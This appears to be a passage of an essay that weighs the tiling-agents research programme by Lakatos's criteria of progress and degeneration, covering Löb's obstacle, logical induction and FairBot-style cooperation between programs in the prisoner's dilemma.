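| Weaver's assertibility | An agent can't act on the news that a proof exists | Excluded middle, and ordinary numbers in endless chains | None |
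| Ahrenbach's logics | Standard logics of knowledge fail under self-reference | Knowledge of one's own knowledge | None |
| Trust without proof of soundness | No consistent theory proves itself sound | The original problem | None |
| Payor's definition of "good" | A program can't accept its equal | A proof in advance about later generations | None |
| Vingean reflection | A repair might depend on predicting the successor | Nothing, but it found no new way past Löb's theorem | A diagnosis of the Gödel machine |
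| Reflective probabilities | Reasoning about one's own probabilities brings back self-reference | Computability | Reflective oracles, a related device with uses in game theory |
| Logical induction | No program can compute reflective probabilities | Guarantees by a known date | The self-trust theorem |
| Updateless tiling theorems | Self-trust covers beliefs but not actions | Rewrites that change several decisions | None so far |
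| Tiling by learning | The agent needs too much knowledge at the start | A guarantee for each separate round | None so far |

The entries in the last column vary in importance. Extending the sound theories to discounted rewards is a real but modest gain. Fallenstein and Soares's finding that a Gödel machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better than carrying on is more surprising, because Schmidhuber had described the machine ten years before anyone named the obstacle.

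The self-trust theorem is the best evidence that the series is progressive. The definition of logical induction refers only to prices, traders and limited losses, not to trust, yet it implies that the market treats its later prices as reliable when setting its present ones. The designers knew about the problem of self-trust and may have hoped for such a theorem, so the result is less of a surprise to them than Mercury's orbit was to physicists. But they didn't write self-trust into the criterion. By contrast, the box that makes the proof work is in Payor's definition because the old definition failed without it.

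Reflective oracles are harder to credit to this series of repairs. They let players in a game hold accurate beliefs about other players who reason as they do, but game theorists had that problem before anyone asked whether agents could trust their successors. The proof that reflective oracles exist takes its method from the proof for reflective probabilities, but it doesn't use the reflection principle.

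### The case for degeneration

The guarantees have become more limited. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's original rule allowed any goal that either holds or fails. Later repairs covered only Π₁ goals, or goals about the next κ steps. Logical induction offers trust that becomes reliable at some unknown time, and the main theorem of 2025 covers rewrites that change a single decision. Parametric polymorphism allowed A1 to build a copy of itself with more memory in 2013, but the theorems published in 2025 do not settle whether it may.

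The same problem also keeps returning. Agents that could wait forever without pressing the button appeared first in the guarded theories, and later in Kosoy's version of κ, Weaver's endless chains and Christiano's probabilities. Payor's definition would also admit them if the goal were to press the button. Lakatos expected a growing programme to meet anomalies and its supporters to turn some of them into successes. Instead, the usual response here has been to exclude the goals that cause the problem.

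Some of the later problems exist only because of earlier repairs. Parametric polymorphism introduced κ, which raised the question of what κ stood for. Model polymorphism gave this falling number a meaning in terms of inaccessible sets, but left open how large those sets have to be. The agent that can't use a theorem from its own notebook has this problem because its repair requires time to pass before it can trust a proof. Carnap's work shifted in a similar way, from scientific theories to coloured balls.

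Several repairs also match Lakatos's descriptions of ad hoc change:

- *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* redefines trust so that the agent no longer has to prove what it couldn't prove. This is close to monster-barring, and as a solution to the original problem it is an empty change.
- Ahrenbach's logics promised safety for agents that consider sentences about themselves, and the paradox of the knower defeats them. That is a failed change.
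- The guard in the 2013 sequence is a patch. It refers to contradictions in ZFC because PA can't rule those out in general, and this has nothing to do with agents or successors.

The programme didn't have much of a plan either. Like Newton, Yudkowsky started from a model he knew to be false, since he never expected a realistic agent to use his first formalism. But Newton could have listed the next few models, whereas in 2013 nobody could have said that nested inaccessible sets, a market in mathematical statements and updateless decision theory would come next. Researchers proposed each one in response to what had gone wrong before.

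Finally, researchers left the programme, and in 2024 Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling in the past and was still working on it. This is the weakest part of the case that the programme is degenerating. Lakatos thought that setbacks naturally lead most scientists to shelve a programme and join one that offers easier successes, and that their leaving doesn't eliminate it.

### The case for progress

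The problem that Yudkowsky posed in 2013 has solutions for agents with a restricted kind of goal. With κ or with nested models, such an agent can approve a successor that has the same theory and the same rule. A reader who had seen only the derivation from Löb's theorem might have concluded that no consistent agent could do this.

The restriction on goals also looks better in light of *Proofs and Refutations*. Fallenstein, Kosoy and Payor used quite different methods but arrived at nearly the same condition, that any failure must show up at some definite step. This suggests that they found the guilty lemma, the assumption that a proof of "this will happen eventually" is as safe to rely on as a proof of "this will never go wrong".

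Some commenters dismissed the button as a silly example because no real agent will wait forever, which is what Lakatos called monster-barring. Fallenstein and Soares gave a better response by asking which step of the agents' reasoning failed, and they traced the failure to trust in statements about an unspecified time.

Π₂ goals are the counterpart to the drilled cube. A ban on all goals like the button is too broad because it excludes them, and Pakhomov and Walsh's endless sequences of theories can handle Π₂ goals, though not Π₃ ones. Pakhomov and Walsh were studying the strength of mathematical theories, not agents, so their proof can't be credited to the repairs. But the repairs had given this boundary a meaning outside logic, as the limit on what an endless line of agents can trust one another to prove.

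The narrowing of the guarantees is therefore mixed evidence. Some restrictions, such as the one for the button, came with an explanation of why the wider claim fails, so people learned something from them. Others, such as the limit to rewrites that change exactly one decision, were added only because the proof needed them, and they support the charge of degeneration until someone shows how to remove them.

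### Two programs that read each other's code

The most impressive use of Löb's theorem for agents is in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, each player scores more by defecting. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

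Each player could instead submit a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. If both submitted the same program, and it cooperated only with exact copies of itself, they would earn 3 each. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 designs depend on this kind of test for identical code. The test is fragile because renaming a single variable in one of the two programs would make them defect against each other.

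*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, replaces the test with a search for proofs. The simplest program of this type, FairBot, cooperates if a theory T, such as PA, proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so it isn't obvious that either can find the proof it needs.

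*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument, which uses Löb's theorem, in an appendix. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. Suppose □C, which means that T proves C.
2. Then T proves that FairBot's opponent, the other FairBot, cooperates.
3. By its rule, FairBot cooperates. So C is true.
4. T can carry out this reasoning from FairBot's code, so T proves □C → C.
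5. By Löb's theorem, T proves C.

The search finds a proof of C, and both programs cooperate.

The two programs needn't be identical. Suppose A and B both follow FairBot's rule but have different code. Let P be "A cooperates with B" and Q be "B cooperates with A". Their rules give □Q → P and □P → Q. If T proves "P and Q", it proves P and Q separately, so by these rules both are true. T can prove this implication, □(P and Q) → (P and Q), so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate.

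FairBot is also safe to use if T is sound. T then proves no false statements, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If both players use FairBot and one switches to a program that defects, that player gets 1 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium.

Line 4 is an instance of the soundness schema, the kind of statement that A1 needed but couldn't have. FairBot can have this one because it acts on a proof of C, and its action makes C true. In the register world, a proof that writing 3 and 5 is safe wouldn't change their product. Löb's theorem is an obstacle in cases like this, where the truth of the conclusion doesn't depend on the proof, but it helps when a proof brings about what it proves.

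FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because it defects only after establishing that no proof exists, and the search for a proof may never end. A real program has to stop at proofs of a certain length, so the proof that Löb's theorem provides must fit within that limit. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs with limited resources, and it gives cooperation whenever the limit is large enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Critch calls the result "parametric" in his title, but his parameter governs the size of the search and is unrelated to κ.

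James Payor later found a shorter route to cooperation, which Demski hopes to use in place of Löb's theorem. Let x be "every program cooperates", and let each program cooperate if T proves □x → x. Then T proves □(□x → x) → x, and the rest follows:

1. x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by Löb's first two conditions.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the programs' rule.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by the first condition.
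5. x, from line 4 and the programs' rule.

This proof needs no self-referring sentence of the kind used to prove Löb's theorem. It also doesn't use the third condition, that whatever is provable is provably provable. That condition holds only with a margin of error in probabilistic systems, so an argument that avoids it may be easier to adapt to them.

### A product of the repairs or a neighbour?

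If program cooperation came out of the repairs, it would be the unplanned success needed to argue that the series is progressive. The two lines of work have close personal links. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* records that the project began at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, the same year Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the obstacle. Bárász, who co-wrote the paper, also worked with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Christiano on reflective probabilities. The paper's acknowledgements include Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai, who both contributed to the work on successors.

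The mathematics has a different origin. Economists and game theorists had long studied programs and cooperation, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* cites work going back to papers by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. The proof for FairBot doesn't depend on any of the repairs. It uses Löb's theorem of 1955 and the program's own rule, without κ, nested models or an endless sequence of theories.

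A more careful program does need the ladder of theories. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 5 by defecting. A shrewder player would check whether its opponent punishes defectors, for example by looking for a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot does defect against such a program, but T can't prove it. FairBot would cooperate if T proved that the defector cooperates, and T proves this only if T is inconsistent. The claim that FairBot defects is therefore equivalent to the consistency of T, and the shrewder player has to reason in a stronger theory such as T+1. But the repairs started from this reliance on stronger theories and tried to avoid it, and logicians had known about it since Turing.

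Program cooperation is therefore separate from the repairs but related to them. The two lines of work share people, a theorem and an interest in agents that reason about agents, and ideas have also moved from program cooperation to the repairs. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* took its approach to successors from the work on cooperation, a tradition that includes Payor's Bot\*.

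### Which claim is the hard core?

Whether the series is progressive depends on what its supporters were committed to. One candidate is the rule that an agent acts only on what it can prove. The protective belt then contains the choice of theory, the form of the goal, κ and the inaccessible sets. On this reading, the main series runs from 2012 to 2015, alongside Weaver's system, and Payor's result is a late addition. The series solved its original problem and explained the failure with the button, but it produced few unplanned results, and those were small. Logical induction belongs to a rival programme that drew people away. By Lakatos's criteria, this series was degenerating by 2015, although Payor has shown that it isn't finished.

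The other candidate for the hard core is the claim that an agent can justify its trust in a successor by reasoning about the successor's design, without predicting its particular actions. On this reading, proofs are one way of reasoning about a design and belong to the protective belt, so the move to probabilities is a change within the programme. The series then includes the self-trust theorem and was progressive at least until 2016. The tiling theorems since then have added new claims but have not yet produced an unexpected result.

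Choosing the core after seeing which choice gives the better verdict would be suspicious. For Lakatos, the core is whatever the programme's supporters have decided to protect, and their own statements here favour treating the broader claim as the core. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares didn't expect realistic agents to rely entirely on proofs, so they were using proof as a simplification, as Newton used his point-like planet.

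The broader core gives researchers little idea of what to try next, which is why so many of the changes look like patches. It could also become so broad that any work on reliable software would count as part of the programme. It does exclude systems that judge a successor by its behaviour, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which approves successors that score well on a set of tasks. That approach has produced working programs, which the tiling theorems have not. But Lakatos held that a programme gives way only to a better one that also accounts for the old one's successes, and good scores on programming tasks don't yet explain when a successor will keep its goals.

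Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction to assign probabilities to mathematical statements in general, so their success may belong to a different programme. Lakatos faced the same question about the chemist William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number. Chlorine, with a weight of about 35.5, seemed to refute him. Physicists working with Ernest Rutherford later found that an element can contain atoms of different weights that no chemical reaction will separate. Chlorine has about three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, which gives an average of about 35.5. Lakatos noted that the decisive step was a by-product of a distant programme, but he still counted the outcome as progress for Prout's. By that precedent, the self-trust theorem may count as progress for the study of successors, even though it wasn't planned as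 part of that programme.

### How long should a programme have?

Prout's supporters waited about 95 years. Lakatos concluded that "one must treat budding programmes leniently", since a new theory always starts out surrounded by counterexamples and needs time to deal with them. The study of tiling agents is about thirteen years old and few people have worked on it, so the lack of unplanned results since 2016 is weaker evidence against it than it would be against a large field.

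The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this lenience makes the criteria useless. If they required people to abandon degenerating programmes, they would have ended Prout's programme in 1860, when the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. But calling a programme "degenerating" has no consequences if people may continue it for as long as they like.

Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisals, not advice. People may keep working on a degenerating programme, provided they admit it is degenerating and keep an honest record of its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem as still open. It also describes an appraisal that went badly wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that attempts to explain IQ differences between groups by environment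 were degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large rises in IQ from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

Feyerabend's objection is a serious one for anyone deciding whether to fund more work on tiling. A verdict of "progressive until 2016 and unproven since" doesn't settle that decision, which also depends on what the work costs and what else the money could fund. Lakatos's demand for an honest account is more useful, because readers can check the account against the published papers. Kosoy's admission that the button paradox had returned is an example of that honesty.
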